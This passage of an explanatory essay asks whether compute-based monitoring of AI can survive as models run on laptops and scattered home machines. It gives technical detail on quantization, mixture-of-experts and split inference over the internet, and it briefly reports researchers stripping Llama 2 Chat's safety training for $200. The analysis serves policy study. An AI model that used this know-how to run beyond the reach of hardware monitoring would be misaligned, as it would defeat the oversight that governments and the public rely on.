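# Can the running of capable AI on dispersed hardware be monitored as chips and algorithms improve?

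## What is being monitored, and the argument that monitoring will fail

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). Governments already do some of this. The United States restricts exports of specialised AI chips, and the European Union places extra obligations on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Researchers have proposed going further, up to international agreements under which inspectors would visit the large data centres where companies build and run AI. These measures are based on the assumption that AI worth worrying about needs a lot of hardware in one place. That assumption gets weaker every year as chips and methods improve and models that run on a desktop computer gain abilities that once needed a data centre. Experts disagree about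 how long hardware-based monitoring can last, and about whether anyone could watch AI that runs on many small, scattered machines.

### Training, inference and weights

A present-day AI model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models. A fairly short program combines the weights with an input to produce an output. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch until the outputs become useful. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question someone has typed.

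A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. The usual standard for comparing speed is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (sixteen binary digits per number) and draws 700 watts. Analysts convert other hardware into H100-equivalents to add up a mixed stock of chips. One H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

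Training a leading model takes so much computing that developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 American executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the case for compute governance, puts it at perhaps a few dozen chips. Running models, known as inference, nevertheless takes up most of the world's AI computing, because so many copies serve so many people. The same paper cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. The total computing used for inference depends on the size of the model multiplied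 by the number of copies running, and much of the later argument is about which of those two numbers a given danger depends on.

The weights are a file. After training, anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model in any country, without paying to train it again and without the developer's knowledge. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Hackers or disloyal employees can steal or leak files that companies mean to keep secret. Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Sastry and colleagues describe a case in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. The model then answered the vast majority of requests for harmful information. So a monitor cannot rely on a model's built-in refusals once the weights are in circulation.

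Consumer hardware here means the phones, laptops, desktop computers and gaming graphics cards that shops sell to the public. Dispersed hardware is a wider term for computers spread over many sites, none of which stands out by size. It includes consumer devices, but also a few servers in an office basement. AI can run on dispersed hardware in two ways. With independent copies, each machine holds a whole model and works alone. With split inference, one model is divided among several machines, which must exchange data for every output and so leave a trail of network traffic that independent copies do not.

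### Why computing power became a point of control

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, and governments have a poor record of restricting the spread of information. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips a better point of control than the other inputs.

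Computing power is detectable, at least in bulk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields, and they need permits and dedicated power supplies. The paper cites one estimate that only around 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.

Computing power is excludable. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has the chip can cut others off by unplugging it. Nobody can similarly cut people off from a file they have already downloaded.

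Computing power is quantifiable, and it is easier to measure than a laboratory's talent. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to influence the supply therefore has only a few companies to deal with.

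Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties, but they rate a finished model "low" on detectability and quantifiability and "medium" on excludability. The case for monitoring hardware depends on this difference, because a monitor who cannot track the model file can still track the machine that has to run it.

The four properties hold to very different degrees on small machines. Detectability declines most, because a desktop computer running a language model looks from the street like any other, and its few hundred watts do not stand out in a household's electricity bill. Excludability is also largely lost, because people already own the devices, and an authority would have to confiscate them or restrict them remotely. American export controls deliberately leave out consumer chips. Any single device can still be quantified, since the maker publishes its specifications,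 but nobody knows the total that would matter, which is how many devices are running AI and for how many hours.

The concentrated supply chain holds up best. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that some of the factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. Governments could therefore, in principle, impose conditions on consumer chips at the point of manufacture, but these would cover only new devices, not the billions already sold.

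In 2024 Sastry and colleagues did not think this mattered much for the strongest systems. They expected phones and similar devices to be unsuited to running the most powerful models, and they did not expect a single actor to be able to control most of that scattered capacity. The second expectation still looks reasonable, but it is less reassuring if one machine or a handful is enough for some purposes, because then nobody needs to control the rest.

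### Four things a monitor may want to know

Monitoring can mean finding out that a computer exists, that it is running AI, which model it is running, or what somebody is using the model for. Each is generally harder to find out than the one before. Claims that monitoring is possible or impossible often concern different items on this list.

The existence of a large site is easy to detect. Satellites can pick out big data centres, and the power lines that feed them are hard to hide. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. For a laptop, there is usually no more evidence than a sales record.

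Showing that a computer runs AI takes more evidence than showing that it exists. Most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, and many mix AI with other work, so a picture of the roof reveals little about what they run. At home, a graphics card that runs a language model can also render video games.

Instruments at the site can reveal only part of what a chip is doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on how states might check one another's claims, describes tamper-detecting meters that would report a chip's power use and its communication with other chips, but could not verify the internal details of the computation. Such meters may show that a large workload is running, and perhaps that it resembles inference. Identifying the model would require the operator's cooperation or hardware with a built-in way to prove what it ran.

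Operators can also misreport which model they have deployed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) counts this among the threats it considers, and sorts twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference by how ready they are. Fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial use, but none of the twenty was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The ratings apply to major commercial providers; the paper treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and does not rate them separately. So even the finding about the fifteen applies only to companies that can be located and have a reason to obey the law. That describes the operator of a declared site, meaning a data centre that its owner has registered with a monitoring authority and opened to inspection, but not someone running a model in a spare bedroom.

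Use is the hardest thing to learn, because the same model on the same chip can help with a chemistry assignment or a chemical weapon, and only the text going in and out shows which. Companies that host models can read that text. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over posts with scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against contacting the police, so knowing the use did not settle what to do about it. Scott Alexander (2026) cites the episode in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* as evidence of how much monitoring already happens. If the attacker had run an open-weight model at home, there would have been no account to ban and no log for anyone to read. Ansari points out that the privacy objection is strongest against checking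 every query, because a record of queries exposes what individual people ask, while a record of a company's training runs exposes business secrets.

Investigators sometimes reverse this order, starting from a harm, such as a fraudulent message or a piece of malicious code, and working back to the machine that produced it. But this happens after the harm is done, and the proposals that rely on hardware are mostly meant to give warning beforehand.

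### The argument in five premises

Two quantities make the pessimistic argument easier to state. Call the required hardware R: the computing capacity that somebody needs in order to run a given dangerous capability at the scale that makes it dangerous. Call the detection floor F: the smallest site or device that a given monitoring system reliably covers. Hardware monitoring can work for that capability while R is larger than F. Technical progress pushes R down. F comes down only when a monitoring authority spends more or intrudes further. The argument then runs:

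1. Human-level thought can run on about 20 watts.
2. Hardware and algorithms will keep reducing what AI needs.
3. Dangerous capabilities will therefore fit on dispersed hardware.
4. Nobody can monitor dispersed computation at an acceptable cost.
5. So controls based on computing power expire.

The human brain supports premise 1. It runs on roughly that much power, so no law of nature requires a capable mind to be the size of a data centre. Chips need not match the brain's efficiency for the argument to hold. In a discussion under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes calculated that silicon a thousand times less efficient than the brain would still cost only about $2 an hour in electricity. The premise does not establish whether or when engineers will get close to the brain's efficiency.

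Premise 2 has the widest support, including from people who favour compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls progress in algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, the most widely discussed structural threat to the approach. Sastry and colleagues had similarly written two years earlier that training to a fixed level of performance requires fewer, cheaper and more decentralised computing resources each year, and so becomes "somewhat less governable".

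The "therefore" in premise 3 holds only if dangerous capabilities come within reach of small machines before progress stalls, and if a few copies are enough to do the damage. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes inference already shifting onto local and private hardware as developers distil large models into smaller ones (that is, train a small model on a large one's outputs). This shift takes users away from the cloud companies that could have checked who their customers were. But a model that fits on a laptop isn't necessarily dangerous, and premise 3 requires models that are both small and dangerous.

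Premise 4 combines a factual claim with a judgement about what is worth giving up. The factual claim is hardly disputed for single copies. Even Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few instances of a low-compute model, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from it entirely.

The debate over how much intrusion is acceptable is livelier. It intensified in July 2026 over Plan A, a proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime on AI chips, which critics called a "global panopticon". Alexander answered that its rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax: factories and buyers register and submit to inspection, and most other people notice nothing. That seems a fair reply, but the rules he defends are mainly for chip factories and data centres. His comparison shows that F can be fairly low for industrial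 hardware without much intrusion, but it is little help with laptops, which are the subject of premise 4.

The hardware needed for a fixed capability falls, but the hardware needed to stay at the frontier has been rising. Controls could therefore "expire" for the models of a few years ago but still work for the newest ones. Sastry and colleagues conclude that how much this weakens compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. If the worry is that one company or state pulls far ahead of the others, relative capability matters and the controls may last. If the worry is that a model can help design a pathogen, absolute capability matters, because the model can still do so after better ones appear.

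Three replies to the argument accept that hardware requirements fall and still resist the conclusion.

AI may need large total amounts of computing to be dangerous. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers performance that comes from inference scaling, meaning more computation spent each time someone uses a model. He observes that if each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and stolen weights lose much of their value to a thief without a data centre. He makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few tasks done well, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

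Another reply is that training may still require a lot of hardware even if inference does not. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that one frontier training run on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines newer methods that could let developers train at that scale on scattered clusters of better hardware. Monitoring training would also protect only against new models, not against weights already in circulation.

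The last is that governments could slow progress itself. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies proposes bans on publishing certain research, backed by export controls and a professional taboo like the one biologists adopted for some recombinant-DNA experiments after the 1975 Asilomar conference. It concedes that the plan depends on stopping soon, because each advance in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed to pose a serious threat.

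## What it takes to run a model on dispersed machines

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's layers (several dozen in a large model), and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and starts again. Whether a machine can do this, and how fast, depends on how much memory it has, how many operations it performs per second, and how quickly it moves data from memory to its processor. When one person runs one copy, operations per second are rarely the limiting factor. This complicates monitoring, because analysts mostly measure hardware in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

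### Memory, arithmetic and bandwidth

A model's weights, also called parameters, have to fit in memory. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, which is more than the 80 GB on an H100. At 4 bits, or half a byte, it takes 35 GB.

The context (the conversation or document so far) also takes up working memory. The computer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical post from a start-up that builds decentralised AI, calculates how much memory they need in Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each token has a key and a value, each made up of 128 numbers, for each of 40 attention heads in each of 40 layers, at 2 bytes per number. That comes to 0.82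 MB per token, or 3.35 GB for a context of 4,096 tokens, compared with 26 GB for the weights. Eight conversations of that length take up about as much memory as the weights. Newer designs need considerably less memory for keys and values.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one for multiplication and one for addition. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 140 billion FLOP per token, so an H100 could produce about 7,000 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit.

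It isn't, because the processor also has to read every one of those parameters from memory for every token. This gives the formula that matters most for small machines:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's most expensive laptop of late 2024 can read 546 GB per second from memory. To generate each token with the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it must read 35 GB in theory and nearer 40 GB in practice, because the common file formats keep some numbers at higher precision. The laptop therefore cannot exceed about 14 tokens per second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the real speed at 8 to 12. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, which allows about 84 tokens per second for the same file, or about 1% of what its arithmetic units could handle.

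Data centres recover much of the other 99% by batching, or serving many conversations at once. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to all of them. By Prime Intellect's calculation, an H100 would need about 295 simultaneous conversations before arithmetic became the limit, though memory for the contexts usually runs out long before that. Batching still greatly increases output. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists a server with eight H100s that produces 3,732 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, on short inputs and outputs. By the bandwidth formula, that server could produce at most about 66 tokens per second for a single conversation.

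Small machines do run short of arithmetic when they process the prompt, before they write anything. The computer can handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it does many calculations with each weight it reads. The software developer Willison relays a comparison of two desktop machines, Nvidia's DGX Spark and Apple's M3 Ultra. The DGX Spark is better at reading prompts because it performs 100 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 26 trillion for the M3 Ultra. The M3 Ultra is better at writing answers because it moves 819 GB of data per second, compared with 273 GB for the DGX Spark.

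The M3 Ultra has about a fortieth of an H100's FLOP/s, but it has a quarter of the memory bandwidth and, in its largest version, more than six times the memory. An inventory that converts chips to H100-equivalents by FLOP/s would therefore badly understate what such a machine can do for a single user.

### Making the file smaller and reading less of it

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. It saves memory and speeds up text generation, because the processor has fewer bytes to read, but it introduces rounding error. Going from 16 bits to 8 has almost no effect on test scores. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) tested two models of about 175 billion parameters on three standard tests, and the average score moved from 75.3 to 74.9 for one and from 70.1 to 70.3 for the other. The method kept about 0.1% of the values, the unusually large ones, at 16 bits.

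At 4 bits per weight, the loss in quality becomes noticeable but small. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts it at 1 to 3 points on an index where the best laptop models scored in the high forties. Some developers now avoid this loss by releasing the model in a 4-bit format to begin with, as All Things How's *Kimi K2.6* describes for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Below 4 bits, users mix precisions. A popular version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, stores most of its weights at about 2 bits and the sensitive parts at 8, which reduces it to 81 GB. Lowering precision further cannot save much more memory, because the files already use only 2 to 4 bits per weight and each weight has to take up some space.

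Mixture-of-experts models reduce the other term in the formula, the bytes read per token. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 744 billion parameters but activates only 40 billion per token, using 8 of 256 experts. The arithmetic and the bytes read depend on the 40 billion active parameters, but all 744 billion must still fit in memory because the next token may need any expert.

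Activating only some of a model's parameters for each token makes it much faster on a laptop. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same machine that runs the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 to 12. The bandwidth formula alone would allow considerably more, so other overheads start to matter at these speeds. Speed on these laptops falls by 30 to 50% once the context exceeds about 10,000 tokens.

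Most large open-weight models now use this mixture-of-experts design. It suits machines with a lot of ordinary memory but little computing power, a description that fits a well-equipped desktop computer better than a data-centre chip. Users have also got around the memory limit by keeping the experts on disk and loading only those each token needs. Willison (2026) reports a trillion-parameter model running this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone. The iPhone generated 0.6 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly 20 minutes.

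### Independent copies and split inference

If a model fits on one machine, the simplest way to disperse it is to run a separate copy on each machine. The copies don't need to communicate, so ten machines do ten times the work of one, however far apart they are.

If the model does not fit on one machine, several machines have to share it, which they can do in two ways. With tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of every layer, and the machines combine their partial results within each layer. With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next, and the last machine returns the new token to the first.

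Tensor parallelism needs very fast links. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, so even one exchange per layer at 50 milliseconds would take about 4 seconds per token. Tensor parallelism works well among machines on the same table. For *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) connected four of Apple's desktop computers with short cables, a set costing just under $40,000, and ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the speed as 28.3 tokens per second on four machines and 21.6 on two. Apple had just released a feature that lets one computer read another's memory directly, which cut the delay between machines from 300 microseconds to under 50. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that this raised the speed of Kimi K2 from 5 tokens per second to 25, which means the delays had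 been taking up most of the time.

By mid-2026 hobbyists had gone further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that the model ran on four desktop machines with 512 GB of memory each, after being quantized to 817 GB (about 2.3 bits per parameter). This is split inference, but all of its traffic stays on cables inside one room, so monitoring internet traffic would not detect it.

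Pipeline parallelism is the only practical way to split a model across machines connected over the internet. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, limits its speed. With N machines in a ring, a delay of t seconds per hop and B conversations at once, the ring produces at most B ÷ (N × t) tokens per second, however fast the chips are.

Take a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is 500 GB, and divide it among five machines that hold 100 GB each. Suppose that 32 billion parameters are active, as in the Kimi K2 models, that each machine moves 500 GB per second, and that a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next. For one conversation:

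- Five hops take 0.25 seconds per token.
- The machines together read 16 GB of active weights, which takes 0.03 seconds.
- The total is 0.28 seconds, or about 3.5 tokens per second.

Nearly 90% of that time goes on waiting for the network, so better chips would hardly help.

When the same five machines handle 100 conversations together, the conversations collectively use nearly every expert, so each machine has to read almost all of its 100 GB at every step. That takes 0.2 seconds per machine, or 1 second for the ring. Adding the 0.25 seconds of latency gives 1.25 seconds for 100 tokens, or 80 tokens per second. Sending the data, roughly 14 KB per conversation per hop, adds about 0.6 seconds on connections of 100 megabits per second and lowers the total to around 55 tokens per second. Each conversation then advances at about half a token per second, which is too slow for live chat. For work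 that can wait, such as going through a large set of documents, daily output matters more, and the ring produces more than 4 million tokens a day.

### Systems that run over the open internet

Petals, a system that Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, showed that strangers could pool their graphics cards to run a model too large to fit on any one card. The main test used BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that would have filled 44 cards of 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing it to 8 bits halved that to 22. On 14 servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America, BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second. The main alternative at the time, running the model on one data-centre chip and fetching the weights from the computer's main memory, could produce at most 0.18 tokens per second.

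Their controlled tests match the latency formula. Cutting the connection speed from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second only slowed three linked machines from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed them to 1.23. A follow-up, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), found the same pattern with Llama 2 70B, which ran on three older 16 GB cards at 2.29 tokens per second with short delays and 1.57 with long ones.

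Later systems have mostly tried to make better use of the time spent waiting. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming cards in separate data centres, about 10 milliseconds apart over public networks. Its scheduler splits each copy of the model into as few pieces as possible to limit delay, and runs as many copies as it can to increase output. On one set of requests, it completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. So even software designed to split a model across machines does best when it comes close to running independent copies.

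In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model among three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania and ran 32 conversations together. Communication took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the same setup inside a data centre. Their own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and lets each card start on the next group of conversations while the last results are still in transit. With the connections throttled to 20 megabits per second, the bottom of the range they give for homes, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second in total, or about 2 per conversation. This was 1.76 times as many as Petals produced.

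For a single conversation, speculative decoding helps most. A small model on the user's own machine guesses the next several tokens, and the large, dispersed model checks all the guesses in one trip around the ring. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the time saved. With N machines, a computing time of t₀ per token and a delay of t₁ per link, producing k tokens one by one takes k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁). If the large model accepts all k guesses at once, the time is k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁, because the network delay occurs once for the whole group. For the five machines above and four accepted tokens, the time falls from 0.93 seconds to 0.33.

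Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to about 2.6 times, though with 8-billion-parameter models on fast data-centre links. Ordinary speculative decoding gave about 2.3 times in the same tests, so their additions account for only a small part of the speedup. Chen and colleagues also found that speculative decoding can slow the model down when it handles many conversations over slow links, because the extra guesses overload the connection. BloomBee switches it off in those cases.

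The most striking result so far is from *Shard*, an open-source project by a developer known as leyten. In June 2026 it ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at about 30 tokens per second on six workstation graphics cards in six American states, with a seventh machine to coordinate. Plain decoding on that network produced 1.87 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses tokens and the large model checks them, raised this only to 1.99 at first, and a shorter return path raised it to 2.94. The speed reached 16.6 when the coordinator began sending many groups of guesses at once instead of waiting for each check to finish. The small model was then the bottleneck, and speeding it up brought the rate to about 30. The smaller gpt-oss-120B reached about 40 tokens per second on three ordinary gaming cards in different states.

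Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* notes that 10 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read, used to count as fast enough. Scattered machines now exceed that with models close to the open-weight frontier. However, each machine in leyten's network needed an open port, and support for connecting through ordinary home routers was still planned. The 744-billion-parameter run also used expensive professional cards. A determined group could cope with both problems, but they mean nobody has yet shown this speed on a random collection of home computers.

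### Why training is harder to scatter

People can run separate copies of the same model without exchanging anything, but machines that train a model together must merge their changes to the weights or they end up with different models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet on several continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The communication problem is easing, but a developer who trains on scattered machines still has to find enough of them for a very large job, organise them and keep them synchronised.

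Training also needs more memory per machine. BLOOM takes 352 GB to run at 16 bits, but adjusting all of its weights by the standard method takes almost 3 TB, because the computer must also store a correction and running statistics for each weight. Methods that leave most of the weights unchanged need less memory. Small machines can easily run them, and people use them to customise open-weight models.

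The line between training and inference is less sharp than it was. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the good attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, and Prime Intellect cites it as a main reason for building a decentralised inference network. That part of training can run on dispersed machines as easily as any other inference.

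Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing weights does not spread capabilities on a large scale, because running a model at scale still takes specialised hardware that usually sits in clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. This is right for anyone who wants to serve millions of people, but the argument is weaker for someone who needs only fifty copies and is willing to buy fifty computers.

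### The price of dispersal

Measurements of GLM-5.2 in several settings give an idea of how much dispersal slows a model. The cloud company Lambda tested it on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and Baseten's *How we built the world's fastest API for GLM-5.2* reports the speed of a service tuned for fast answers. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a smaller setup of four desktop machines side by side.

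| Setting | Tokens per second, one conversation | Tokens per second, all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Six workstation cards in six states (leyten) | about 30 | not given |
| Four desktop machines in one place (Nvidia forum) | 27 | 52.5, with four at once |
| One eight-chip server (Lambda) | about 41 | 1,264 |
| Service tuned for speed (Baseten) | over 280 | not given |

The scattered cards handle a single conversation almost as well as an ordinary data-centre server. But the server can run about thirty such conversations at once, which matters most to people who need to run many conversations.

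Slow reading of prompts is a further handicap that the table does not show. Software agents work through long files and keep rereading their own history, so they spend a lot of time on prompts. MindStudio describes a test in which the four-machine Kimi K3 cluster and a hosted service each built a working version of the same app. The cluster took about 4 hours and the hosted service about 15 minutes, mainly because the cluster read prompts more slowly.

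Without batching, each token also takes more energy. Eight H100s at full power draw 5.6 kilowatts, so at 3,732 tokens per second Llama 3.1 405B uses about 1.5 joules per token, not counting cooling and the rest of the server. An M3 Ultra desktop could generate at most 4 tokens per second with a 4-bit copy of that model. Geerling reports that the machine draws under 250 watts, so at that speed it would use up to about 60 joules per token, or forty times as much.

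Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap, because a server handling many requests at once has to read most of the experts, while a machine serving one user reads only a few for each token. One M3 Ultra ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1 at 21.1 tokens per second, using at most 12 joules per token. At that rate, a million tokens take about 3 kilowatt-hours, which is less than a dollar's worth of household electricity in most of the United States. The inefficiency would ruin a company that competes on price, but it would not stop an individual or a group that isn't seeking profit.

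Split inference is less reliable than running independent copies because it needs all its machines at once. If each of five machines is available 95% of the time, all five are available together only 77% of the time. When a machine drops out, its part of the working memory is lost. The 2023 Petals paper tested this with a small model and simulated failures. When one transfer in a thousand failed, a system that restarted from scratch slowed from 15.5 tokens per second to 0.48 on 1,024-token texts. Petals, which stores past inputs on the user's machine so that a replacement server can rebuild the lost memory, slowed only from 10.7 to 7.8.

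Trust is harder to fix with software. Every machine in the ring has to decrypt the data it processes, and leyten acknowledges that a malicious participant could reconstruct part of a user's text from that data. People with something to hide would therefore want to own all the machines in the ring or use a model small enough to run whole on each one.

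## How fast the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks

A model that fits whole on one machine avoids the delays and the trust problems of splitting a model across several. So a lot depends on how much capability developers can get into a model of that size, and on how quickly that changes. Published estimates of the speed run from barely 1.1× a year to more than 100×, partly because the data are poor and partly because people measure different things. Cheaper chips let more people buy a given machine. Chips that need less energy make the machine harder to notice. Better algorithms reduce the operations or the memory a task takes, so the machines people already own can do more. (A rate of 3× a year means that the requirement falls to a third each year.)

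### Chips

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4× a year. Energy efficiency has improved at nearly the same rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on 500 large systems, found that FLOP/s per watt in the leading ones grew 1.34× a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing halves about every 2.4 years.

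Some of the past improvement will be hard to repeat. Lower-precision number formats raised performance per dollar by up to ten times, and many models already run at 4 bits or fewer.

For one person running one model, memory and bandwidth matter more than FLOP/s but have improved more slowly. The bandwidth of Apple's best laptop chip grew about 1.2× a year, from 400 GB per second in November 2023 to 614 in March 2026, by the figures in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. The maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. If models had not improved, better chips would have brought them onto small machines only very gradually.

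### Training with less computation

Most of the literature on algorithmic efficiency is about training. Researchers choose a fixed level of performance and track how the number of operations needed to reach it changes from year to year. They usually measure performance by loss in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

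The standard estimate is that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about 3× a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), for which the research group Epoch AI compared 231 language models by date, training computation and how well they predicted text, and estimated how much of the improvement larger scale could not explain.

There are good reasons to think the true rate is higher, and some to think it is lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so the estimates are fitted to only a handful of models. One common method also assumes that every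 laboratory has equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the rate up to nine times slower. A reason to think the rate is higher is that the older figures leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) offers a guess that progress on loss alone had recently fallen somewhat below 3× a year, because companies had shifted their effort to reinforcement learning and better data.

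A different dispute, over which innovations produced the gains, matters more for small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), researchers tried to identify the innovations behind the gains of 2012 to 2023, which the earlier work put at a factor of 22,000. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much extra computation it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

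Their explanation is that the largest gains appear only at large scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the two curves to 10^23 FLOP and including the other improvements gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. But no experiment went above 10^18 FLOP, so this result relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, objects that the tests removed only six innovations, all older ones, and did not include the fine-grained mixture-of-experts designs or newer training methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have described.

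Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion using a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. By comparison, published estimates of the transformer's reduction at large scale range from 10 to 50 times. Josephson also points to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most valuable improvements were also the kind that work best in large training runs.

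If this is right, someone who trains small models from scratch has benefited much less than the headline rate suggests, because a factor of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5× a year. Small developers would depend on what larger ones publish, as they mostly do in practice.

None of these rates measures the hardware needed to run a model. Developers can train a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size. This takes more computation during training, but less each time the model runs. The hardware needed for inference can therefore fall even in a year when training becomes no more efficient.

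### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

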